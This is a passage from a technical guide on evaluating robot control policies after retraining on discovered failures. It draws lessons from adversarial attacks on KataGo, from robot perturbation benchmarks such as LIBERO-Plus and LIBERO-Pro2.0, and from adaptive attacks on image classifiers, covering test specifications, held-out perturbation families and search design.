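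This is much better evidence than a repeat test. The same attack method had succeeded on the base controller at 3 degrees, so its failure at 5 degrees is hard to blame on a method that never works. But the paper refers to one failed trial, followed by the re-attack with wider limits, and doesn't report how many attackers the researchers trained. If each run converges on one strategy, a few failed runs could miss a weakness that another run would have found.

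Another comparison in the paper measures how much force it takes to make the robot fall, rather than only whether it falls. The researchers trained each attacker across a range of force limits, then lowered the limit until the robot stayed on its feet. The smallest force that still caused a fall was larger after the controller was fine-tuned on attacks than before, and the fine-tuned controller faced a newly trained attacker. A new search will nearly always find some failure if its limits are wide enough, so reporting how far the limits had to widen is more informative than reporting whether the search found a failure.

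### Old and new attackers in Go

Go allows a more thorough version of the same experiment, because games take little compute to simulate and the score is unambiguous. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network with lookahead, measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it considers before each move. Later work put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits. The attackers lose to human amateurs but beat KataGo by steering it into blunders.

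The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. Wang and colleagues added a rule that forbids such passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program. When they ran the same attack method again, the new attacker learned an unrelated strategy, now known as the cyclic attack, in which KataGo forms a ring of stones, doesn't detect that the ring is in danger, and loses all of it at once. This attacker won 95.7% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

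The attack from the new search also won 97.3% of its games against the unpatched program, so the cyclic weakness existed before the patch and the first search had missed it. Robot testers can make the same check by running the failures from a fresh search on the base policy. If the base policy also fails, the training search missed an old weakness and the developer needs a broader search. Otherwise, retraining broke something, and the developer needs better protection against forgetting.

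KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a version playing with 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the attacker against the retrained program, the attacker won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo was playing with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later attacked networks with more than twice as much of this training. The original attacker never beat the defended program, but fine-tuning the attacker raised its win rate to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence.

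In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attackers to the training data. At 4,096 visits, one of them had won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network but won only 3% against the May 2024 network. At 512 visits, the other went from winning 91% of its games to winning none of 200. Testing with only those two attackers would have suggested that the network was repaired. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned an older attacker against the May network, and it won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

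Most of these attacks are variations on capturing a ring. A human player sees them as one trick, and someone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against them all. KataGo evidently doesn't generalise in the same way. Grouping robot failures by watching them is therefore risky, since two failures that look alike to a person may still need separate repairs.

One of the two attackers whose positions entered training in February 2024 had learned a different attack, which makes KataGo give away two stones for no benefit in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. To encourage exploration, Tseng and colleagues had started this attacker from an early version of the original one, which hadn't yet learned the cyclic trick. The new attack worked poorly on most other versions of KataGo. KataGo's developer found that older networks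 also misjudged these positions, and thought it more likely that the attacker had specialised in one network than that retraining had introduced the weakness. Replaying an attack on the base policy can therefore miss an old weakness if the attack is too finely tuned to the retrained policy.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried to keep training against new attacks until none were left. In each of nine rounds, they trained the program on a mix of games against the latest attacker (18%) and ordinary practice games (82%), then trained the attacker against the improved program. The final program beat every attacker from the earlier rounds.

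Tseng and colleagues tested the retrained Go program against three attackers that no defence round had trained on. One was the ninth-round attacker, which continued the same line of attackers. The other two were validation attackers, trained separately and without access to the intermediate programs. They named one after atari, the Go term for a stone that the opponent can capture on the next move, because it leaves many of its own stones in atari. The other stalls by passing on its first few moves. In the table, a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day, and a dash means that no figure was stated for that setting.

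| Attacker | Starting point | New training (GPU-days) | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ninth round | Eighth-round attacker | 1,005 | – | 59% | 42% |
| Atari | Early version of the original attacker | 1,237 | 81% | 4% | – |
| Stalling | Original cyclic attacker | 211 | 91% | 5% | – |

At 512 visits, well above the superhuman threshold, the final program lost most of its games to both validation attackers. At 4,096 visits it won nearly all of them. If Tseng and colleagues had tested only with validation attackers at that setting, they would have had good reason to call the program robust. But the ninth-round attacker won 59% of its games at the same setting and still won 42% at sixteen times the lookahead. An attacker independent of the training loop makes a test fairer but isn't necessarily strong. Here the ninth-round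 attacker, which had the longest history, was the strongest.

The nine rounds did make the program somewhat harder to exploit. At 4,096 visits, the original attacker won 97% of its games against the undefended program, while the best attacker against the final program won 59%. Training that best attacker also took more than three times as much compute, counting all the rounds that led to it. But the retraining weakened the program's ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended program beat the final one in 66% of games.

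Tseng and colleagues report that the atari attacker used less than 5% of the final program's compute, but 21,681 of that program's 28,296 GPU-days went to its original training. Training the program in all nine defence rounds took only 282 GPU-days. The atari attacker used more than four times as much compute as the retraining it defeated, and across the nine rounds the attacks used 18 times as much as the defences. The stalling attacker appears to have needed little compute only because it started from an attacker that had already taken 2,223 GPU-days. A robot developer who limits a test search to a small fraction of the compute used for retraining may be giving it far less than these experiments needed.

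### When the attacker gets stuck

The defence seemed to do well in rounds five, six and eight. The attackers from those rounds won relatively few games against the programs they trained against when those programs used 16 or more visits. A developer who stopped after the eighth round could have reported that the newest attack mostly failed.

The ninth-round attacker later beat all of those programs, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the intermediate programs were probably no more robust than the final one, and that the attackers trained against them had got stuck refining the first trick that partly worked. The attacker also got only about 300 GPU-days of training in the sixth and eighth rounds, compared with 1,005 in the ninth. As the researchers say, the evidence isn't conclusive. Those programs may have taken longer to attack even if just as many attacks existed.

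Whether an attacker made progress depended on small choices in its training. In the fourth round, the attacker won only 3% of its games when it moved straight on to an opponent with 64 visits, but it improved after the researchers restarted it against an opponent with four visits. In another attempt, the researchers started an attacker from KataGo's network and trained it against the undefended program. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, although the original attacker beat that program 97% of the time.

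In that last case, the search made no progress toward a severe and well-known weakness in KataGo, so a failed search can be very weak evidence of robustness. A tester can catch the most obvious cases of an inadequate search by running it with the same settings and budget on a policy with known failures, usually the base policy. If the search finds no failures there, then finding none in the retrained policy is no evidence of robustness. Success on the base policy makes the retrained policy's result stronger evidence, though the search may still be too weak to find any failures that remain. Rerunning it from other starting points helps reduce that risk.

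These results concern KataGo networks released up to May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger and stronger networks that KataGo began releasing that month.

### How a manipulation policy's failures shift

More recently, *RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tracked failures from one version of a robot policy to the next, retraining VLAs over two rounds on three simulated benchmarks. In each round, a language-model agent reads a sample of the current policy's failed rollouts and sorts them into recurring kinds, such as hovering over a bell without pressing it. For each kind, the agent writes a detector that recognises the failure in a recorded rollout and a recovery program that completes the failed step. Successful recoveries then become training data.

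The policies' success rate rose from 79% to 93% on RoboTwin, from 79% to 91% on RoboCasa, and from 23% to 34% on six long household tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K. After the first round, the researchers applied the old detectors, unchanged, to the retrained policies' failures. The table gives the percentage of failed rollouts that the detectors assigned to the correct kind of failure.

| Benchmark | Old detectors, base policy | Old detectors, retrained policy | Revised detectors, retrained policy |
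| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 97 | 54 | 96 |
| RoboTwin | 94 | 60 | 93 |
| RoboCasa | 94 | 72 | 94 |

Some of the drop probably has nothing to do with retraining. The agent wrote the old detectors after reading some of the rollouts counted in the first column, so the detectors had an advantage in that column. Results on separate test episodes are a fairer guide. On RoboTwin, the share of failures that the old detectors couldn't account for rose from about 10% under the base policy to 40% after one round. On BEHAVIOR-1K it rose only from 18% to 24%, and on RoboCasa it barely changed. The shift in failures looks well supported on RoboTwin and less certain on the other two.

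When failures do shift to new kinds, counting only the known kinds makes a repair look better than it is. On RoboTwin, the share of all episodes that failed in one of the targeted ways fell by about two-thirds after the first round, from 18.8% to 6.0%, but total failures fell by only about half.

Results on a meat-canning task suggest that new failures appear partly because the retrained policy reaches later steps more often. The robot has to open a cabinet, take out a jar, open its lid, fetch a sausage and put it in the jar. Under the base policy, 51% of attempts ended with the jar still in the cabinet. One round of retraining cut that to 12%, but the share of attempts that got the jar out and then stalled at the lid rose from 24% to 40%. After the second round, 79% of attempts got past the lid, and fetching the sausage became the main obstacle. No version of the policy completed the whole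 task.

The policy had rarely reached the lid, so nobody could see how badly it handled lids. These failures could have surfaced after retraining even if the retraining damaged nothing and the first search was careful. For tasks with several steps, testers should record the step at which each rollout fails, because a search that records only success or failure would score all three versions of this policy the same.

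Qi and colleagues collected ordinary rollouts with new random seeds and didn't search for especially hard conditions. Their results show that everyday failures can change after retraining, but not how bad the worst case is.

*SPHINX* (2026), a training method for driving policies, diagnoses the policy again after each update. The updated policy drives again, and descriptions of its latest failures seed the next set of test scenarios. This keeps the diagnosis current and avoids the problem with outdated detectors. However, each round's scenarios then become training data, so evaluating the final policy still requires a separate search whose results are not used for training.

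### How far the Go evidence applies to robots

The Go percentages are close to irrelevant for predicting how often a robot will fail in ordinary use. An attacker that wins 81% of its games picks every move to exploit one particular opponent, whereas nobody sets the lighting in a kitchen to make a robot fail.

They are more relevant to R, the worst failure probability within the allowed limits. A bad combination of bowl position and camera angle exists whether or not anyone is looking for it, and the tester's search takes the attacker's role. The comparison with Go is closest for disturbances that unfold over time. The attacker in the walking experiments reacts to the robot at every control step, as a Go player responds to each move, and a person jostling a robot arm can do something similar. An object's position and the table's colour are usually fixed before the rollout starts. A policy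 has fewer such conditions to cover, so retraining may repair a larger share of them than it did in Go, though how much larger is an open question.

Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in most settings. The program is far better than any human on average, an opponent can only make legal moves, and the researchers already knew the main weakness. If robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, they expect it to be harder in open-ended settings. The argument has some force, but they also suspect that self-play contributes to the weakness, since a program that practises only against itself may never explore certain positions. A VLA that learned from human demonstrations doesn't share that cause, though it may well have other blind spots. The Go results are therefore weaker evidence about how fragile a given robot will be than about testing, where old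 attacks repeatedly made programs look more robust than they were.

The partial gains are also hard to carry over to robot policies. Much of the final Go program's resistance appeared only with thousands of visits per move, and a VLA that turns images directly into actions has no equivalent setting to increase. But few robot testers can devote thousands of GPU-days to one attacker, so a new search on a robot policy may find nothing because it ended too soon.

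In robot manipulation, a direct test would be to rerun Zhao and colleagues' search on each of their retrained policies, with the same perturbation space and search budget. A second run on the base policy, from a new random start, would show how much the search's results vary without retraining. Replaying the base policy's confirmed failures on each retrained policy, and the reverse, would then separate old weaknesses from new ones.

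## Setting the test conditions and holding out kinds of perturbation

The result of a fresh search depends on what the search may change and what counts as a failure. A tester who adjusts either after seeing the first results can make the same policy look robust or fragile, often without meaning to. The tester should therefore record both choices, with a date, before the test search starts. For a retrained policy, the tester must also decide how much the test conditions should differ from those used in retraining.

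### The written specification

The table lists what to fix, with invented entries for the bowl task.

| Item | Example entry | What a later change could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | Ten named tasks, with their exact instructions | Dropping the hardest task removes its failures |
| Success criterion | The correct bowl rests on the plate, released, within 60 seconds | Allowing 90 seconds turns slow failures into successes |
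| Perturbation families | Placement, lighting and camera pose, alone or together | Banning combinations removes failures that need two causes |
| Numerical limits | Camera tilt of up to 10 degrees | Raising the limit to 40 degrees can make any policy fail |
| Timing and rates of change | Pushes start after the grasp and build up over at least half a second | Allowing sudden jolts creates new failures |
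| Impossible scenes | Discard a scene only if the bowl is out of the arm's reach | A vaguer rule lets the tester discard awkward failures |

The success criterion needs exact wording. In Zhao and colleagues' hardware trials, a rollout succeeded if the gripper got around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes, even if the arm didn't lift the bowl. Adding a lifting requirement after the trials could have turned some successes into failures with no change in the policy. For walking robots, Shi and colleagues trained separate attackers to cause falls, collisions between the robot's base and its own leg, and excessive knee torque, and a controller that never falls can still fail by the torque criterion.

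Perturbation limits should come from measurements where possible. Motion capture data supported Shi and colleagues' 3-degree limit on orientation errors, showing that the real estimator erred by almost that much on a flat indoor floor. Their attack failed at 2 degrees, so lowering the limit to 2 degrees after seeing the robot fall would have removed the failure from the results without changing the policy.

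They also let each disturbance change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second control step, so the orientation error took at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3 degrees. Without a penalty for abrupt changes, their attackers tended to flip between the two extremes, which real sensor errors rarely do.

The timing of a perturbation can matter as much as its size. The benchmark *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds 42 kinds of perturbation to LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Some are in place before the rollout starts and others begin partway through. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 6.3% of rollouts when the camera changed beforehand and 60.8% when it changed partway through. But when the object's target location changed, the policy did better with the change beforehand (56.7%) than partway through (29.2%). If an entry specifies only "camera changes", the tester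 can choose the easier timing later.

Sometimes the specification turns out to be wrong, for example because a lighting setting makes the simulator draw the bowl in the wrong place. The tester can then correct it, record the reason, and rerun both the base and retrained policies under the corrected version. The tester should also keep the original results, so that readers can judge whether the correction favored the result the tester wanted.

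### Telling a hard scene from an impossible one

If the bowl is out of the arm's reach, every controller fails, so the failure shouldn't count against the policy. But a tester who can discard scenes as impossible can also discard real failures, so the decision should be based on evidence that doesn't come from the policy under test.

Zhao and colleagues dropped scenes that the base policy always failed, and the number of usable failures left depended heavily on the policy. When they sampled 800 scenes uniformly from the allowed ranges, this rule left no usable failures for π0-FAST, an average of 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5. At least one policy could therefore complete the task in many scenes from those ranges, but a tester who relied on π0-FAST would have had no reason to think any of them possible.

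*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a starker case. In one group of tasks, 16 of 17 policies never succeeded under one mid-rollout disturbance, while LingBot-VA succeeded every time. But using a stronger policy as the filter doesn't solve the problem. On the same tasks under a different perturbation, LingBot-VA never succeeded, while the much weaker OpenVLA succeeded in 81.7% of rollouts.

A motion planner or a person steering the robot can provide independent evidence. Two other checks are possible:

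- A controller with full state information, meaning the true positions, speeds and forces, can attempt the task in simulation.
- If only the appearance of the scene has changed, the tester can replay the recorded actions of an earlier success.

Any success proves that the task is physically possible. A failed check is only weak evidence that it is impossible, since the planner may have run out of time or the operator may have made a mistake. It is therefore better to sort scenes into three groups: shown to be possible, shown to be impossible (by geometry, for instance), and undecided. The tester discards only the impossible scenes and reports the undecided ones separately. Only found failures need checking, because a scene in which either policy has succeeded is already known to be possible. Whoever does the checking should not know which policy failed.

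When a perturbation affects what the robot can sense, checking that the task is still physically possible isn't enough. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced every camera image with a black frame, and success fell to nearly zero. A planner given the true object positions would complete those tasks easily, but the policies couldn't see the objects, so their failures aren't a fault. For changes to lighting, blur or the camera, a better check is to have a human operator attempt the task using only the robot's own camera images.

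Instructions raise the same issue. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026) includes conditions that replace the instruction with random words or remove it. If the scene allows several tasks, no controller can know which one to do. Success in such a condition would suggest that the policy is ignoring language, which is useful to know but separate from robustness.

A controller used to check whether a push can be withstood may be given the current force on the arm, but it should not be given the next one. Otherwise, it could brace for a push that no real controller could predict, and the tester would count an unavoidable failure against the policy.

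### New values, new combinations and new families

With the conditions fixed, the tester can decide which of them to keep out of retraining. The choice determines what a good result means.

| What is new in the test | Example | Claim that a good result supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values within a trained family | Retrained on dim light, tested in bright light from the side | The policy handles lighting more generally, within the stated limits |
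| A combination of trained families | Retrained on lighting and pushes separately, tested on both at once | The repairs still work together |
| A whole family | Never retrained on pushes, tested on pushes | The retraining helped with a kind of problem it wasn't aimed at |

The last claim is the broadest. Testing it requires the developer to leave a family out of both the training search and the retraining data. Leave-one-family-out testing does this for each family in turn. With five families (object shape, placement, lighting, camera pose and external pushes), it could run as follows:

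1. Run the training search with four families, say all except pushes.
2. Retrain a copy of the base policy on the confirmed failures.
3. Search pushes alone, with the other four families at their default settings, against the base policy and against the retrained copy, using the same search budget for each.
4. Start again from the base policy with a different family held out, until all five have had a turn.

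Holding out each of the five perturbation families in turn produces five retrained copies of the policy. Two more copies make the results easier to interpret. One is retrained on all five families to measure how much better a policy does on pushes, for example, when it has practised them. The other gets the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations. If it improves on pushes as much as the copy retrained without them, the found failures added nothing beyond the effect of extra training.

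The design tests the retraining method, not the policy that the developer will deploy. A sensible developer deploys the copy retrained on all five families, which leaves none of them held out. To make the claim about that copy, the developer needs a sixth family, such as changes in friction, that nobody used at any stage. If retraining seven copies is impractical, holding out one family is still informative, as long as the developer picks it before seeing any results.

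The tester must also define the boundaries between families of perturbations. Although a shadow and a dark tablecloth have different sources, both darken the area around the bowl, so retraining on one could help with the other. That improvement is useful, but calling it robustness to a new kind of perturbation would overstate it. Families that affect the policy through different routes, such as lighting and pushes, provide a more demanding test.

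### Searching combinations

A policy that passes a separate search in each of the five perturbation families may still fail when two families are combined, and there are ten possible pairs. Shi and colleagues' strongest walking controller, for example, withstood each of three kinds of disturbance alone but fell under any two together.

One balanced way to hold out pairs is to arrange the families in a ring: shape, placement, lighting, camera pose, pushes, and back to shape. The developer retrains the policy on the five pairs of neighbours, and the tester searches the other five, such as lighting with pushes. Each family then appears in two trained pairs and two held-out pairs. If the policy fails on a held-out pair, the reason can't be that it was never trained on one of the two families, or never trained on any pair.

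Low success under a combination isn't by itself a sign of a special weakness, because two separate difficulties add up. Let s₀ be the success rate under default conditions, s_A and s_B the rates under each perturbation alone, and s_AB the rate under both. If each perturbation reduces success by its own factor, regardless of the other, then

s_AB = s_A × s_B / s₀.

If a policy succeeds 96% of the time without perturbation, 80% under perturbation A and 60% under perturbation B, its expected success rate under both is 50% (80% × 60% / 96%). Only a result clearly below that suggests that the two perturbations make each other worse. Fei and colleagues use a covariance measure that is negative exactly when the success rate under both falls below this expected value. They ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times per condition on pairs drawn from six kinds of perturbation, and the measure was consistently negative.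 The formula applies to fixed conditions, not to the worst cases from two searches, since each search picks its own conditions.

Combinations also need their own feasibility check. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0.5 succeeded in 93.3% of default rollouts, 70.0% under one perturbation and 92.5% under another. The formula predicts about 69% for the two together, but the policy succeeded in 12.5%. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* concludes that robustness to single perturbations doesn't reliably carry over to combinations.

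That may be true, but four other policies scored between 9.2% and 12.9% on the same pair, and it would be odd for five different policies to share a weakness so closely. The benchmark has eight evaluation tasks, and 12.5% is one in eight. The combination may have made seven of the tasks impossible, or the simulator may have applied it wrongly. The benchmark's creators reviewed all 1,648 task variants over six rounds, watching π0.5 attempt each one, but those variants had only one perturbation each. Having a person attempt the combined tasks would help show which explanation is right.

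### What published experiments have held out

Some papers, such as *STRONG-VLA* (2026), deliberately keep certain perturbations out of fine-tuning and use them only for testing. *LIBERO-Plus* has an accidental hold-out that is more instructive because the paper reports results for each family of perturbations separately.

Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful rollouts, which they made by replaying recorded actions in scenes with new lighting, backgrounds, camera views and instructions, as well as image noise and extra objects. They did not vary the arm's starting pose in training, but their benchmark does. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while success under starting-pose changes rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Another version of OpenVLA-OFT scored 31.9% on starting-pose changes without this training. The retraining therefore helped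 little with the kind of perturbation it left out. The camera result is also a fairly easy test of new values, since the training angles were only 5 degrees from the test angles.

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports wider benefits on a real robot arm. Its method, RoboART, predicts which changes to the scene will hurt a policy's performance without testing the robot under those changes. An image-editing model alters ordinary camera images, for instance by turning the table blue. RoboART then measures how far the policy's internal representation of each edited image is from its representations of normal images. If many edited images are far from the normal ones, RoboART predicts a low success rate.

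The policy picked up objects in about 65% of attempts under normal conditions. RoboART ranked blue light, a blue table background and a different table height as the most harmful of twelve changes to those conditions. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut success to about 10%. Majumdar and colleagues collected about an hour of demonstrations, or roughly 100 attempts, in each of the three changed conditions. They then fine-tuned the policy on a mix of 20% new data and 80% old.

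Success in those three conditions rose by a factor of two to seven. It also rose by a factor of two to five under the other light and background colours, red and green, for which they had collected no data. They call this cross-domain generalisation.

By the definitions above, red and green light are new values in a trained family, because the policy was trained on one unusual light colour and one unusual background colour, then tested on others. Calling each colour its own family would make the claim sound broader without changing the evidence. The original twelve changes also included a person standing near the table and four distracting objects, and retesting the policy on those would have been a stronger test. It already performed fairly well on them, so it had less room to improve, but a retest could have shown whether fine-tuning had made it worse. A developer could also fine-tune on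 table height alone and then test lighting.

The multiples are also uncertain because each condition had only 20 attempts. Chance could easily explain a rise from two successes to four, but is a much less likely explanation for a rise from two to ten. Success also improved under normal conditions, so some of the gain may come from additional training of any kind. Still, an hour of data per condition is not much, and the result is a good reason to expect some carry-over between colours.

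### Does a held-out family matter in practice?

A developer might object that some families of perturbation were left out of retraining because the robot will never meet them. If a factory bolts its cameras to a steel frame and checks them daily, failing a test with a large camera tilt doesn't matter, and retraining to pass it could waste effort or harm performance in ordinary conditions.

The objection holds for conditions that can't occur, and the specification should leave those out. But every family in leave-one-family-out testing can come from the developer's own list of expected conditions, so nobody has to test anything irrelevant. For example, one copy of the policy is tested on pushes without having trained on them, while the other four copies do train on them.

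The better reason for holding out a family is that lists of expected conditions are incomplete. The robot will eventually meet a condition that nobody listed, and the held-out family is an imperfect stand-in for it. Five families are a small sample that the developer chose, and success on all five when held out does not guarantee success on a sixth. If the five results are similar, they give a rough idea of what to expect from an unlisted condition. If retraining helps greatly with two held-out families and not at all with the other three, nobody can predict whether it will help with an unlisted condition.

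### What fixed benchmarks add

A fixed benchmark tests every policy on the same list of perturbed tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* has 10,030 such tasks in seven families. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) applies 22 perturbations to 40 tasks at three levels of severity and runs each combination five times, for a total of 13,200 rollouts.

Policies from different laboratories and years can be compared if they are tested on the same tasks, but not if a search picks different conditions for each policy. For example, *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a newer policy, ABot-M0, succeeded on 80.03% of the *LIBERO-Plus* tasks without further training on perturbed scenes. Fei and colleagues' policy scored 79.5% after such training.

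Designers can also include test conditions that a failure search with a feasibility check would discard because success is impossible. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that some high-scoring policies carry out the usual grasping motion even with the target object removed, which suggests that they are repeating a memorised movement. The earlier LIBERO-PRO benchmark exposed similar memorisation by changing objects, starting states, instructions and surroundings.

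For any robot, the overall score depends on which perturbations and tasks the benchmark includes. Ten of the 22 perturbations in *LIBERO-MOR* affect vision and two affect the environment, so vision counts five times as much as the environment. Fei and colleagues removed tasks that all or most of their baseline models could solve, so the score is lower than it would be over all the tasks they generated.

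The main weakness of the list for judging a retrained policy is that it stays the same whatever the policy's weaknesses are. If retraining moves a weak spot to a camera angle between two listed ones, the benchmark will miss it every time. Developers can also train on conditions close to the published ones. Fei and colleagues' retraining raised the overall score on their own benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus*, from 67.9% to 79.5%. On the 22 *LIBERO-Pro2.0* perturbations that are in place before the rollout, the retrained policy scored 59.2% and the version without this training scored 59.3%. With the camera change in that group, the retrained policy succeeded about 10% of the time, averaged over the four sets of tasks, compared with 92.8% for camera changes on *LIBERO-Plus*. The two benchmarks change the camera in different ways and use different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but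 a claim of robustness to "camera changes" means little unless it gives the limits of those changes.

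## Adapting the search to the retrained policy

The simplest fresh search reruns the old algorithm on the retrained policy with the same settings. Researchers who attack image classifiers found that tests like this are too easy to pass. Many published defences passed them but then failed against attacks designed for the specific defence. These adaptive attacks became the standard test as a result, and the method carries over to robots with some changes.

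### How the standard arose

An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find one by following the gradient, which measures how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's output. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven seemed robust because their gradients were no longer useful to an attacker. The adversarial examples still existed, and attacks tailored to each defence broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

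A robot developer could easily repeat the mistake behind one of these defences, thermometer encoding, which turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Ordinary gradient attacks don't work on such inputs, so its designers wrote a new attack that did. They trained the classifier on the images this attack found, then tested it with the same attack, and it got 80% of the attacked images right. Athalye and colleagues cut that to 30% with a stronger attack, because the training had taught the classifier to resist only the weaker one. A classifier trained on adversarial examples without the encoding still got 47% right, so adding the encoding had made the classifier easier to fool.

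Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the stated limits on what an attacker may do. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing with default attacks or with the attack used in training. Even if the training attack was the strongest available at the time, it probably no longer is, because training has tuned the defence against it.

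By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included some adaptive attack. Yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of all thirteen defences they picked from leading conferences, without needing new techniques. A common fault was that a defence's designers had borrowed an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to change it for their own. Attacks still need to be adapted to each defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, report that adaptive evaluation overturned the robustness claims of twelve language-model defences.

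Athalye and colleagues couldn't push two of the nine defences below their claimed robustness. Both defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples, much as a robot developer retrains a policy on found failures. But the better of the two still classified fewer than half of the attacked images correctly, and training on one kind of pixel change gives only limited protection against other kinds.

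### What the searcher should receive

For a retrained robot policy, the defence is the retraining itself. It is completely specified once the developer has frozen the weights and written down how they were produced. Athalye and colleagues would grant an attacker at least the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the freedom to query the model, which for a robot means running rollouts under any permitted conditions. An adaptive search benefits from more than that:

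- The weights of the base and retrained policies, or at least their internal activations. Activations can steer a search, and running both policies on the same images shows where retraining changed the actions most.
- All the found failures, including any that the developer left out of the retraining, with the reason.
- The data mixture, meaning which rollouts the policy trained on, how many came from each scene, and how much of the original training data the developer kept.
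- The training search's settings, such as its algorithm, limits, starting point, scoring rule and budget.

In computer security, the usual reason for this openness is that a real attacker may learn how the defence works. For most robots, the reason is that a few thousand rollouts can't cover a perturbation space with 25 dimensions, and knowing about the retraining helps the tester decide where to search. A tester with less information could in principle find the same failures with more rollouts. If the developer withholds the weights for commercial reasons, the tester can still run an adaptive search with the remaining items, but finding no failures is then weaker evidence that the policy is robust.

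The searcher should not control the random draws. A failure that occurs only under one hand-picked random seed is bad luck rather than a weakness in the policy. The searcher may know how the policy samples, but the confirmation rollouts need new draws.

### From a hypothesis to a search

Tramèr and colleagues began each of their thirteen evaluations by reading the paper and source code for reasons the defence might still be vulnerable. They then built an attack around the most promising reason and revised the attack based on what went wrong. The same approach works for retrained policies. For example, Zhao and colleagues' retraining recipe suggests four hypotheses about why a policy might still fail.

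| Fact about the retraining | What it may have missed | Where to aim the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It used only scenes that the base policy sometimes completed | Scenes that the base policy always failed | Those scenes, once someone has shown the task is possible |
| It used only the shortest successful rollout from each scene | Recovering after a missed grasp | Scenes where the retrained policy succeeds slowly or after several tries |
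| The training search began with small variations on the default layout | Scenes near the edges of the allowed ranges | Starting points near those edges |
| It added back only a tenth of the original training data | Skills that the original data taught | Small changes to the default scenes |

In the second row's example, Zhao and colleagues kept only the shortest successful rollout for each scene, because several different demonstrations of the same scene can confuse a policy that learns by imitation. But the shortest success is also the least likely to contain a mistake and a correction, so the retrained policy may be poor at recovering from mistakes. Success rates alone would not reveal this weakness. This is only a hypothesis, since the original demonstrations may have taught recovery well enough. To test it, the tester should compare scenes that provoke a missed first grasp with equally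 unusual scenes that don't.

It's best to test one hypothesis at a time with the simplest search that could confirm it. Tramèr and colleagues built attacks that were consistently simpler than the ones the defences had already withstood, and they note that a simple attack is easier to diagnose when it fails. If a search over three perturbation families with a learned scoring function finds nothing, there are many possible explanations.

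### Starting near the old failures and far from them

Some runs should start close to the training search's failures. Retraining may have fixed the failures in the exact scenes in the data but left the policy weak a few centimetres away, and a run that starts nearby can find this with little searching. Mirror images of old failures are also good starting points, because the walking controller retrained on pushes from one side still fell when pushed from the other.

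*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) suggests that records of old failures can greatly reduce the testing needed to find new ones. The researchers tested a simulated humanoid trained to stay on its feet, which fell so rarely that random testing needed about 110,000 episodes to find one fall. They therefore trained a neural network to predict falls from the starting pose, using records of earlier versions of the controller, which fell more often. Their search drew many random poses, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. This took 33 episodes for the median of five controllers.

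Replaying the exact poses that had caused falls during training, most recent first, took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. That was about a tenth as many as random testing needed, but about 300 times as many as the predictor needed. The pattern in the failures carried over much more than the individual cases did.

The method assumes that the final controller fails in ways related to its predecessors, and Uesato and colleagues say that the method is insufficient when the new failures look nothing like the old ones. The assumption is riskier for a retrained policy, because their earlier controllers were stages of one ordinary training run, whereas retraining on found failures deliberately removes the pattern that a predictor would learn. Corso and Kochenderfer's results support the same concern, since searchers that kept most of their old network usually ended up performing worse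 than a new searcher.

Other runs should therefore start far from anything the training search tried. With CMA-ES, this means centring the first batch of scenes on a distant point and discarding what the optimiser learned from the base policy. A search like Q-DEG, which sorts scenes by the policy's activations, also needs a new map and a new record of which regions have produced failures, because retraining changes the activations.

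From many distant starting points the policy may fail every time, which gives the optimiser nothing to follow, and some scenes may be impossible. The tester can move such a start back toward the default layout until the retrained policy sometimes succeeds. None of these experiments shows how to divide the budget between near and far starts. A reasonable default is to fix an even split in advance and report the two sets of results separately. If only the near runs find failures, the repair was probably too narrow. If only the far runs do, then probably either the training search missed part of the space or retraining made the policy worse there.

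### When success or failure is too coarse a score

A search improves by comparing scores, so it stalls when most scores are equal. Under Zhao and colleagues' scoring rule, a scene's failure rate could only be 0, 25, 50 or 75%. If the search had rewarded a scene only for exceeding the highest failure rate found so far in its region, it could not have progressed there after finding the first 75% scene.

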